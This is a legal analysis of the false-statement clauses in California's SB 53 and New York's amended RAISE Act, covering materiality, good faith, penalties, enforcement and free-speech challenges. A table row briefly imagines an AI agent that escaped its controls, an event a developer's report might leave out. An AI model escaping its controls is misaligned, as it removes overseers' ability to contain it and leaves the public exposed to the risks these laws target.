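- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework.

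The two prohibitions overlap because a framework is a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A large developer that falsely claims to have run the biological tests in its framework violates both. The rule on frameworks still makes some violations easier to prove. A developer that falsely claimed to have finished its annual review of the framework might argue that the claim was about an administrative matter, not risk, but it could hardly deny that the claim was about compliance. Smaller developers do not have to publish a framework, but one that did so voluntarily and then lied about following it would probably still violate the general rule, because the lie would be about its management of risk.

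The definition of catastrophic risk includes only risks that are "foreseeable and material", so a developer might argue that its model posed no such risk and that its statements therefore could not have been about one. A court should reject this circular argument because it would exempt false reassurances, which the clause most needs to cover. The subject of a statement depends on what the speaker asserts, so "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" is about catastrophic risk whether or not the risk exists.

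The clause does not limit the form of a statement or its audience. By contrast, the next subdivision, on redactions, applies only when a developer "publishes documents", so the drafters knew how to limit a rule to publications. The California Legislature also instructed courts to construe the Act liberally. Based on the clause's wording, it would apply to common kinds of statements as follows.

| Statement | Is it covered? |
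|---|---|
| The chief executive tells a podcast that no outside tester has found a dangerous capability | Yes, if the chief executive speaks for the company |
| A blog post calls a model "our safest yet" | Probably not, because the claim is too vague to tie to catastrophic risk or to disprove |
| An engineer makes a claim about testing on a personal account | Only if the company authorised or adopted it |
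| A confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services leaves out an agent that escaped its controls | Yes, if the omission makes the rest of the summary misleading |
| An incident report misstates how a thief obtained model weights | Yes, if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |

Of these, the confidential reports are the least certain to fall under the false-statement clause, because the Act separately penalises a large developer for failing to "transmit a compliant document". The text gives little support to a developer who argues that this penalty alone governs reports to the state and that the false-statement clause protects the public. According to the findings at the start of the Act, reporting should give "the government and the public" accurate information, and officials who receive a false summary have no public version to compare it with.

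The prohibitions name only the developer, so an executive who lies in an interview may expose the company to a penalty but would not personally owe one under the Act. SB 1047 would at least have required an officer to sign the compliance statement.

### Material errors, and material to whom

In SB 53's phrase "materially false or misleading", the adverb most naturally applies to both adjectives, so a trivially misleading statement would not break the law. The adverb could in theory modify only "false", but the law would then treat a minor half-truth more harshly than a minor lie. The drafting history also supports applying it to both. SB 1047 would have banned "false or materially misleading statements", which required materiality only for misleading ones, whereas SB 53 puts the adverb before both adjectives. The drafters may simply have borrowed a familiar phrase, but the phrase would still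 mean the same thing.

Lawyers are likely to borrow the definition of "materially" from the United States Supreme Court's securities fraud decisions, which are the most developed guide to the same words. Those decisions interpret federal laws that protect investors, and no court has to follow them when it interprets SB 53. A California court could instead look to state consumer law, under which judges ask whether a statement is likely to deceive members of the public.

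In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a company had left important facts out of a document asking shareholders to approve a sale of its assets. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It rejected a looser test, covering any fact a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies would then bury shareholders in trivial information.

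The test is harder to apply to AI safety because the public does not vote on a model's release. The findings in SB 53 suggest two substitutes for the reasonable shareholder: officials deciding whether to investigate or legislate, and members of the public deciding whether to trust or use a model. Officials are the more workable choice because they make definite decisions that an error about a pathogen test could plainly change. A developer would prefer that the test use an ordinary customer, who might not care how many biologists tested a chatbot.

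*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer, Basic, that publicly denied discussing a merger while it was negotiating one. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Applied to SB 53, this test would favour the state, because the harms in question are so large. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 million, so a reasonable official would want to know about evidence that raised the chance from 0.1% to 1%. However, an error is not material merely because it concerns a grave harm. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in a test score will rarely change anyone's decision, even if the test concerned a pandemic.

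### Opinions, predictions and promises

Much of what developers publish about safety is opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards reduce this risk to an acceptable level". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the federal government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still break the law if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false factual claim or misleads readers about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers advised the opposite.

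By analogy with *Omnicare*, a developer that says it believes its model is safe implies that someone has checked. If nobody ran the tests, or the testers advised against release, the statement may mislead even if the chief executive sincerely believes it. But *Omnicare* does not require a speaker to reveal every doubt. Dissent from one engineer among fifty would not normally make the company's opinion misleading, though dissent from the head of the safety team might.

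The good-faith exception matters only if a statement is false or misleading. If a court followed *Omnicare*, a sincere but unreasonable opinion would not violate the clause for that reason alone. The state would have to show that the developer had implied a basis for its opinion that it did not have.

A prediction such as "Our next model will not cross our danger threshold" does not become a false statement when the model later crosses the threshold, but it may be misleading if early tests already suggested that it would. A promise is false when made only if the company does not intend to keep it. However, the Act separately penalises large developers for failing to comply with their frameworks. If a large developer promised in its framework to delay risky releases and then broke the promise, the Attorney General could sue without proving that anyone had lied.

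### When silence misleads

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that stored fuel oil had not told investors about an international rule likely to reduce demand for one of its main products. Federal regulations may have required it to disclose this. The Supreme Court still held that pure silence does not violate the securities rule against misleading statements, but half-truths do. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake is silent if he doesn't mention it to his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

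SB 53's clause fits that distinction well because it applies only to a "statement". The developer that mentions three reassuring biologists and omits a fourth has told a half-truth. If it had published nothing about biology, it would not have broken the false-statement clause. However, a large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Leaving them out means failing to publish a compliant document, which carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement. For large developers, the Act therefore avoids much of the gap that *Macquarie* left in securities law. Smaller frontier developers have no duty to report test results, so they can lawfully say nothing about them.

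It is less clear what happens when a true statement becomes false. Suppose the fourth biologist reports a month after the post appears. The clause forbids making a misleading statement, not leaving an old one online. But the state could argue that the company makes the statement again whenever it repeats the claim or links to the post. Correcting the post would be safer for the company.

### The good-faith exception

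The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. It would not protect a press officer who honestly wrote that outside biologists got no useful help from the model but hadn't asked whether all of them had reported their results.

What counts as reasonable will probably depend on how much time the speaker had and how easily the company could have checked. A company that spends weeks preparing a system card has less excuse for a false statement than an executive answering an unexpected question on the radio. The potential harm should matter too, since a reasonable person checks more carefully before reassuring people about a biological weapon than about a minor software fault.

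The Act does not say whether a court judging a company's good faith should add together what different employees know. In a large company, the person who writes a statement may not know about test results that a colleague has seen. This is less of a problem for the state because the Act also requires reasonableness. A court could accept that the company acted in good faith because the author was sincere, but still find that it was unreasonable to publish a claim about tests without asking the people who ran them. Developers can protect themselves by having the relevant team approve each safety claim and by keeping a record of the evidence behind it.

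### Who has to prove what

The Act does not assign the burden of proof for the clause. Under California's Evidence Code, each party must generally prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, and courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies. The Attorney General would then have to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer would have to prove that the statement was honest and reasonable. Both would presumably have to meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not.

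The developer probably bears the burden of proving that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The enacted text says the prohibition "does not apply" to such statements, which is how legislators normally write an exception, and the developer holds most of the evidence about what it knew. However, the committee's analysis summarised the amendment as though good faith were part of the definition of a false or misleading statement, which would require the Attorney General to disprove it. A court concerned about free speech might prefer that reading. Even then, the Attorney General would need to disprove only one of the two conditions, and carelessness is usually easier to show than dishonesty.

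### The penalty, and what counts as one violation

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

The exemption of smaller frontier developers from this penalty appears deliberate, since the findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies. But it could also spare some important developers, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has much revenue. The exemption depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company that grew from $100 million to $2 billion in 2026 would not face the penalty until 2027. The Attorney General might still sue a smaller developer under the Unfair Competition Law, which makes a breach of another statute a separate violation, but the maximum penalty under that law is normally $2,500 per violation.

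Section 22757.15 provides for civil penalties but does not mention injunctions, which SB 1047 would have expressly allowed the Attorney General to seek. To obtain an order that a company correct a misleading system card, the state would probably have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law or a court's general powers.

The Act does not define a violation. It penalises a developer that "makes a statement" in breach of the clause, which suggests that violations are counted by the statement, not by the days it remains online or the number of people who read it. A developer that put the same false test result in a system card, a blog post and a letter to the state would probably have made three statements and face a maximum penalty of $3 million. If it had also skipped a test that its framework required, that would be a fourth violation. It is unclear whether two false sentences in one document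 count separately.

In California consumer cases, the total penalty can depend heavily on how courts count violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Courts will probably count more cautiously under SB 53, because counting every copy of a document at $1 million per violation would produce absurd sums. They must also set each penalty according to the violation's severity, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total.

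A time limit may also constrain enforcement. The Act sets no deadline for suing, but California's general limit for suits to recover a statutory penalty for the state is one year. If that limit applied and ran from the day of the statement, a developer could escape the penalty for a false statement discovered 13 months later. The Attorney General would argue that the year starts when the falsehood is discovered.

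### How the state could detect a false statement

SB 53 gives the state fewer ways to check developers' statements than SB 1047 would have. Under the vetoed bill, the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted safety protocols and audit reports, and developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. SB 53 contains neither rule. The Attorney General can still subpoena documents under general investigative powers, but needs a reason to open an investigation first.

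A company's confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services could contradict its public statements, for example if it told the office that its internal controls had failed but told the public that they had worked. The public could not compare the two, because incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employee reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employee reports to other state agencies, but it has no similar provision for the summaries of internal risk, which the office must restrict to staff with "a specific need to know". A lawyer in the Attorney General's office who was investigating a false statement could claim such a need, but SB 53 does not require anyone to look for contradictions.

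The Act protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations, and they can use the state's whistleblower hotline. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. Every quarter, the company must share these reports with its directors and officers, except those the employee has accused.

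The protection against retaliation is fairly strong. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Staff outside the covered group, such as a press officer who realises that a statement is false, keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

The bill stopped covering contractors in September 2025. The committee acknowledged that outside testers and auditors would therefore have no protection under it. The fourth biologist in the running example, who knows that the company left out an unfavourable result, is in this position. SB 53 does not prevent the company from ending the biologist's contract or enforcing a confidentiality agreement, although other laws might.

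The number of cases will also depend on funding. The Assembly floor analysis, published as the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that hiring enforcement staff would cost the Justice Department at least a few hundred thousand dollars. An amount near that minimum would pay for very few lawyers, and the companies they faced could spend far more on a single case.

### Whether the clause rewards saying less

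A false-statement provision may discourage openness. A developer that publishes 200 pages of test results has many more chances to be wrong than one that publishes five. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise developers to publish less detail, which would leave the public knowing less about the models than before the law.

Because of the publication duties, a large developer cannot escape liability by staying silent, but it can still be vague. The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer might comply by writing that it had assessed biological risk, used outside evaluators and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, and the Act encourages but does not require them to follow the industry's best practices on disclosure. The minimum requirements are lower for smaller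 developers.

The good-faith exception helps developers that carefully check the details they publish. If a number in a long report turns out to be wrong, the developer can produce the records behind it and owe no penalty. But proving good faith takes time and legal fees, which the developer would have avoided by leaving the number out. The exception therefore reduces the incentive to publish less but doesn't remove it.

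Vagueness carries some risk, since even a short summary can be a half-truth if it omits the one alarming result. Customers, investors and governments also ask developers for evidence of safety, which gives companies a commercial reason to publish it. On balance, the objection has little force for the documents that large developers must publish. It is stronger for voluntary material, such as detailed blog posts, long interviews and raw test data, which a company can stop producing without violating the Act.

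## New York, 2025 to 2027: the RAISE Act's clause before and after its amendment

New York's false-statement clause matches California's almost word for word. It replaced an earlier clause whose violations were harder to prove and carried ten times the penalty. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to file a statement about themselves with the state, and they can owe a daily fine for false information in it.

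### Two texts of one Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes was the lead sponsor of the original bill, which is dated 27 March 2025 in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). Both houses passed it on 12 June, but it did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she signed it on 19 December. Her approval depended on legislators passing changes that brought the Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

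Legislators introduced the follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 6 January 2026. The second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). For three months, the enacted law differed from the one she had announced. Her December press release, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, gave maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, but the text she signed the same day provided for $10 million and $30 million.

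The amendment repealed the entire original article, replaced it with a new one, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. On a literal reading, the old clause was in force during those eight days, though nobody appears to have tried to use it.

Some guides to the Act still describe the repealed text. A summary in the National Law Review says developers must not "knowingly" make false statements, but also describes the oversight office that the amendment created. A compliance officer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that New York allows careless false statements.

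| | Signed December 2025, since repealed | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Large developers, measured by spending on computing | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk; large ones, measured by revenue, also on their frameworks |
| State of mind | The developer must know | No knowledge needed, but a good-faith exception applies |
| Where the statement appears | In, or about, documents the Act requires | Anywhere |
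| Omissions | Expressly covered | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop or correct | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

### What the state gained

The amendment helps the state most by removing the need to prove knowledge. Under the original clause, the developer would have faced no penalty for the press officer's honest but careless claim about the outside biologists unless the Attorney General showed that the developer knew about the fourth biologist's result. The Attorney General could have argued that a company knows whatever its staff know, as the European Commission did in the Facebook case, but American courts disagree about when they may combine the knowledge of several employees.

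Under the amended clause, she only has to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. The company can still plead that it acted reasonably and in good faith, on the same terms as in California. But the dispute is then largely about what the company checked before it published, and emails and approval records can usually settle that more easily than the question of what somebody knew.

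The amended clause also covers more kinds of statement. Summaries of the original clause differ on its scope. The National Law Review describes a ban on false statements "in documents produced under the Act", while the *Guide to the RAISE Act* says the ban applied to statements "in, or regarding," such documents. If the *Guide* is right, an executive who misdescribed the company's safety protocol in an interview would have broken the original clause. Under either description, a developer that told a legislator its models posed no danger would not have broken it, if the developer didn't mention a required document. The amended clause covers both statements.

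Section 1425 limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A false claim about an unreleased model that a company trains and runs entirely in California would fall outside the Act. The limit matters much less for released models, which New Yorkers can normally use.

### What the state lost

The original clause prohibited knowing omissions as well as false or misleading statements. The amended clause covers only statements, so omitting information does not violate it unless the omission makes a statement misleading. As in California, this makes little difference to large developers' transparency reports, which must include the results of risk assessments anyway.

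The difference is greater where the Act requires little detail. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a report of a critical safety incident must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A developer could supply all of these without mentioning that the same fault had appeared in two earlier tests. The original clause would have covered that omission if it was knowing and materially misleading. Under the amended clause, the Attorney General must identify words in the report that the omission made misleading, such as a claim that the fault was unexpected.

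Another weakness is that the Act does not require developers to correct their incident reports. They must file within 72 hours, often before they understand what went wrong, and "may" file an amended report when they learn more. A developer whose first report was honest and reasonable but wrong would therefore not break the false-statement clause by leaving the report uncorrected, unless it repeated the claim.

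The amendment also removed two duties that would have made lies easier to prove. The original Act required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the Attorney General their safety protocols on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Under the amended Act, developers must keep what they redact, but nobody has an express right to see it.

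Finally, the amendment exempted some companies from the penalties. The original Act counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, so a start-up that had spent that much but earned little would have faced a $10 million penalty for knowingly making a false statement. Under the amended Act, it faces no penalty until its revenue exceeds $500 million.

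### The lower penalties

For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty fell from 2% to 0.2% of annual revenue for a first violation, and from 6% to 0.6% for each later one. As in California, the court sets the amount according to the violation's severity.

New York's penalties for repeated violations are still higher than California's. If a court counted three false statements as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). The original Act would have allowed $70 million.

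That calculation assumes that a "subsequent violation" is any violation after the first. A developer would argue that the higher maximum applies only to companies that offend again after a court has penalised them, in which case three statements in a single lawsuit would cost at most $3 million. The Act does not settle the point. The ordinary meaning of "subsequent" favours the state, but judges often read penalty provisions narrowly when the wording is unclear.

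The Act also doesn't require the first violation to be of the same kind as the later one. If a court had already penalised a developer for publishing a transparency report late, the developer's first false statement could carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the original Act would also have let the Attorney General seek court orders to stop a violation (injunctive relief) or rulings that one had occurred (declaratory relief). The amended penalty section mentions only monetary penalties. However, the Act preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. She could probably use it to make a company correct a series of misleading statements. She might also use it against smaller frontier developers, which owe no penalty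 under the Act.

New York probably also allows more time to sue. Its general time limit for suing to recover a statutory penalty is three years, compared with one year in California.

### The disclosure statement and the $1,000 daily fine

Under Section 1428, which is separate from the false-statement clause, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The developer must also pay its share of the cost of administering the Act.

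Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) calls this filing a declaration of compliance, but the section doesn't ask companies to say that they comply with anything. The statement must give:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means anyone with 5% or more, and for a listed company anyone with 50% or more;
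- three people whom officials can contact.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes.

If a company submits false information, the office that administers the Act can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct it. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it need not go to court. The penalty requires no proof of knowledge or carelessness, and the good-faith exception does not apply because it covers only the general clause. The section also does not require the error to be material. In principle, the office could fine a company that innocently gave an old address, but the word "may" in the penalty provision allows it to let minor errors go.

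A year of uncorrected false information would cost a company $365,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $950 a minute, so the daily fine is about one minute's revenue. The fine would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to reach the maximum for a single first violation of the general clause. The section also does not make clear when the fine starts. "Fails to correct" could cover every day since the company filed the statement, or only the days after somebody pointed out the error. On the second reading, a company could file false information, wait for the office to notice and then correct it without being fined.

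The requirement resembles a licence in that no large developer may operate without a current statement, but the office has no express power to reject, suspend or revoke a statement. The same department's rules for cryptocurrency businesses do let it suspend or revoke their licences.

Section 1428 lists operating without a current statement and submitting false information as separate failings, which suggests that a false statement still counts as filed. The state could argue that a statement containing false information is not "current", so the company is operating unlawfully. Even if a court agreed, it would be very unlikely to stop a company from running its models because of a wrong address. A lie about safety in a system card would not affect the registration at all. The section therefore imposes a duty to register, backed by a small fine, and under it a developer cannot lose its right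 to operate for being dishonest.

The office could make the statement more useful by asking for more information, since it decides the form and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If it asked companies which models they had deployed or when they last reviewed their frameworks, a false answer would carry the daily fine even if it was given in good faith. A developer might object that the section concerns identity and contact details, not safety, but the wording seems broad enough to allow such questions.

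### The Attorney General and the new office

Only the Attorney General, currently Letitia James, can sue for the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. In November 2026 she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit is part of her Economic Justice Division and will provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

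The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the state's Department of Financial Services, handles filings and rules. Hochul announced it in January 2026 as a general authority on online safety and technology (National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026)). Under the RAISE Act, it receives incident reports, disclosure statements and confidential summaries of risks from models that developers use internally. It can impose the daily fine, but it cannot penalise a false statement under the general clause.

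DIGIT may share incident reports and internal risk summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's Act has no equivalent provision for the internal summaries. A New York official who noticed that a confidential summary contradicted a developer's public claims could therefore send it to the Attorney General, who can sue. As in California, however, the RAISE Act does not require officials to look for such contradictions, and it keeps the reports and summaries from the public.

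DIGIT can also write regulations. Section 1429 allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information after an incident and copies of developers' frameworks. More specific requirements would make the false-statement clause easier to enforce, just as precise questions help the European Commission. DIGIT could perhaps explain what makes a statement "materially" misleading, though courts would not have to accept its view.

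Private citizens cannot sue for violations of the Act. They can report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, which may review them but does not have to. Because the Act leaves other remedies in place, a deceived customer could still try to sue a company under New York's consumer protection law. Someone who never dealt with the company would have much more difficulty.

### No protection for employees who report

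The Act as amended does not prohibit retaliation against employees who disclose serious risks, contrary to the National Law Review's summary. The New York State Legislature lists the article's ten sections, and none of them concerns employees. The sections on reporting and violations don't contain a rule against retaliation either.

Employees in New York must instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general whistleblower statute. It protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law. From 1 January 2027, such conduct will include making a materially false safety statement. With some exceptions, employees must make a good-faith effort to raise the matter with their employer before going to a public body.

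This general law may protect outside testers better than California's specific one. Section 740 covers former employees and individual independent contractors, whereas California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53. The fourth biologist could therefore be protected if the developer had hired them directly to work in New York. A biologist employed by an outside laboratory would probably have no protection against the developer, which could stop using the laboratory. New York has no equivalent of California's requirement that large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

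James still issued an alert in September 2026 asking workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct at AI companies, and offered a secure portal for confidential complaints (Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). Confidentiality may reassure some employees, but it protects them poorly when only three or four people knew the fact they reported.

### Preparations before 1 January 2027

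DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*).

In its filing guidance, the Department of Financial Services asks for summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Summaries for the first quarter of 2027 should therefore arrive by the end of April unless a developer agrees to a different schedule. DIGIT appears not to have proposed any regulations by early December. New York normally requires 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, so only an emergency rule could now be in place when the Act takes effect. Developers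 will have to interpret the false-statement clause without official guidance on its terms.

Both enforcers are still hiring. In September, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee, with more to follow (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the Act. James has chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, to lead the ASSET Unit. In late November, James's office was still looking for lawyers to staff the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

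The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports that the state budget provides $10.4 million to implement the Act, including computer systems. Large developers will pay the office's running costs through assessments. If ten companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.04 million, slightly more than the maximum penalty for a first false statement.

In November Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced models independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists could still check some claims about released models, for example by trying to reproduce a stated refusal rate, but they could not tell whether a company had hidden an unfavourable test of an unreleased model.

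Hochul is considering additions to the Act, including a "kill switch" requirement for advanced models, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The proposed second version of the Act would do more to expose false statements, because it would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors (StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Until legislators pass a similar bill, enforcers will depend mainly on developers' own filings, tests of released models and employees who come forward.

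## Challenges to state AI laws since December 2025: free speech and federal preemption

Developers can argue that California's and New York's clauses violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, and Congress can override the clauses with a federal law. The EU's fines face neither risk. No court appears to have ruled on either clause as of early December 2026, so the best evidence of how they would fare comes from older cases and from suits against other state laws.

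### When the First Amendment protects a false statement

Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law that made such lies a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. The majority rejected the government's argument that false speech has no constitutional protection. It accepted that governments may punish fraud, defamation, perjury and lies to officials, all of which do some harm beyond being untrue. The six justices split between two tests, but both require a state that bans lies to show a real harm and explain why a narrower rule would not prevent it.

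Businesses have less protection when they talk about what they sell. In *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity, but held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. To restrict accurate commercial speech, a state must show that it has a substantial interest and that its rule directly advances that interest without going further than necessary. It can ban a misleading advertisement without showing any of this.

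Courts apply a separate test to laws that force companies to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention those costs. It held that a state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law requiring pregnancy clinics to post notices about abortions available elsewhere.

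The test for compelled speech matters for the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports. It does not directly affect the false-statement clauses, because a developer can obey them by saying nothing.

| | Rule on false speech in general | Rule on commercial speech | Rule on compelled disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Applies if a court decides the card is not commercial | Probably applies, since the card describes a product to people who may use it | Applies to the parts the law requires; test results are factual, but judgements about risk may be controversial |
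| Blog post | Applies to arguments about AI policy | Applies to claims about the company's own models and tests | Does not apply, because nobody has to write the post |
| Statement to a regulator | Allows punishment, as a lie to officials | Rarely needed | Applies to the duty to file a report |

A system card can be commercial speech even if it does not look much like an advertisement. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom manufacturer's mailed pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease as commercial speech, even though they discussed a public issue. It did so because the pamphlets were advertisements, referred to a product and served the company's economic interest. A system card also refers to a product and serves its developer's economic interest.

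The California Supreme Court went further in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had denied in press releases and letters that workers in its Asian suppliers' factories were mistreated. The court held that these denials were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The United States Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal and then dismissed it without a decision. California courts would therefore probably treat a blog post about outside biologists as commercial speech, but federal courts and New York's courts need not follow them.

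### Whether the state may judge claims about future risk

Developers' strongest free speech argument would concern predictions. Suppose a chief executive writes in an essay that AI will not make pandemics more likely. Experts and legislators are debating this claim, and nobody can yet prove it true or false. An Attorney General who had campaigned for stricter AI laws could sue over it under the clauses. Even the three justices who would have upheld the medal law in *Alvarez* warned that penalties for false statements on matters of public concern could suppress true ones. The developer could add that the clauses single out one subject and a small group of speakers, and that they punish carelessness as well as lies.

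The states have good answers to most of these objections. If courts followed *Omnicare*, a sincere prediction would break the law only if it implied a factual basis that the company lacked. The materiality requirement and the good-faith exception would also exclude trivial errors and honest claims made on reasonable grounds. A judge, not the Attorney General, decides whether a statement was false. The clauses apply equally to a developer that exaggerates the danger of its models, for example to win support for rules that would burden its rivals.

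The clauses cover only one industry, which is not necessarily a defect either. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a state may regulate price advertising in a single industry if it thinks the risk of fraud is greater there. Legislators could argue that the risk is also greater among frontier developers, which hold most of the evidence about their own models.

The lack of a knowledge requirement is harder to defend. It causes little difficulty for commercial speech, since the Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading advertising without proving intent. Outside commerce, the Supreme Court has usually required some proof of fault. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), it allowed a fraud suit against charity fundraisers but stressed that the state had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers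 knew their statements were false. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states hold publishers liable for carelessly defaming private people, but only to compensate for actual harm. The California and New York penalties are meant to punish rather than compensate, and the Attorney General need not show that anyone was harmed.

The clauses would therefore probably survive a challenge to their whole text. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a company challenging an entire law on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That would be difficult here because system cards and reports to officials are the statements the clauses most obviously cover. Courts are more likely to protect particular statements, such as policy essays, or to make the Attorney General prove dishonesty when a statement is not commercial.

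### xAI's suit over training data

The closest current case concerns a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including who owns the data and whether it contains personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

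Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) dates his decision to 4 March, while Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* gives 5 March. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between companies' models. xAI had also argued that California wanted to influence its models' opinions by exposing supposedly biased data. The judge noted that the language about bias came from a labour group that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator.

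xAI's trade secret claim failed for lack of detail. The company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and did not show how its datasets differed from its competitors'. According to Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. The judge did not finally decide that the law is constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

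xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state argued in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026) reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The judges heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

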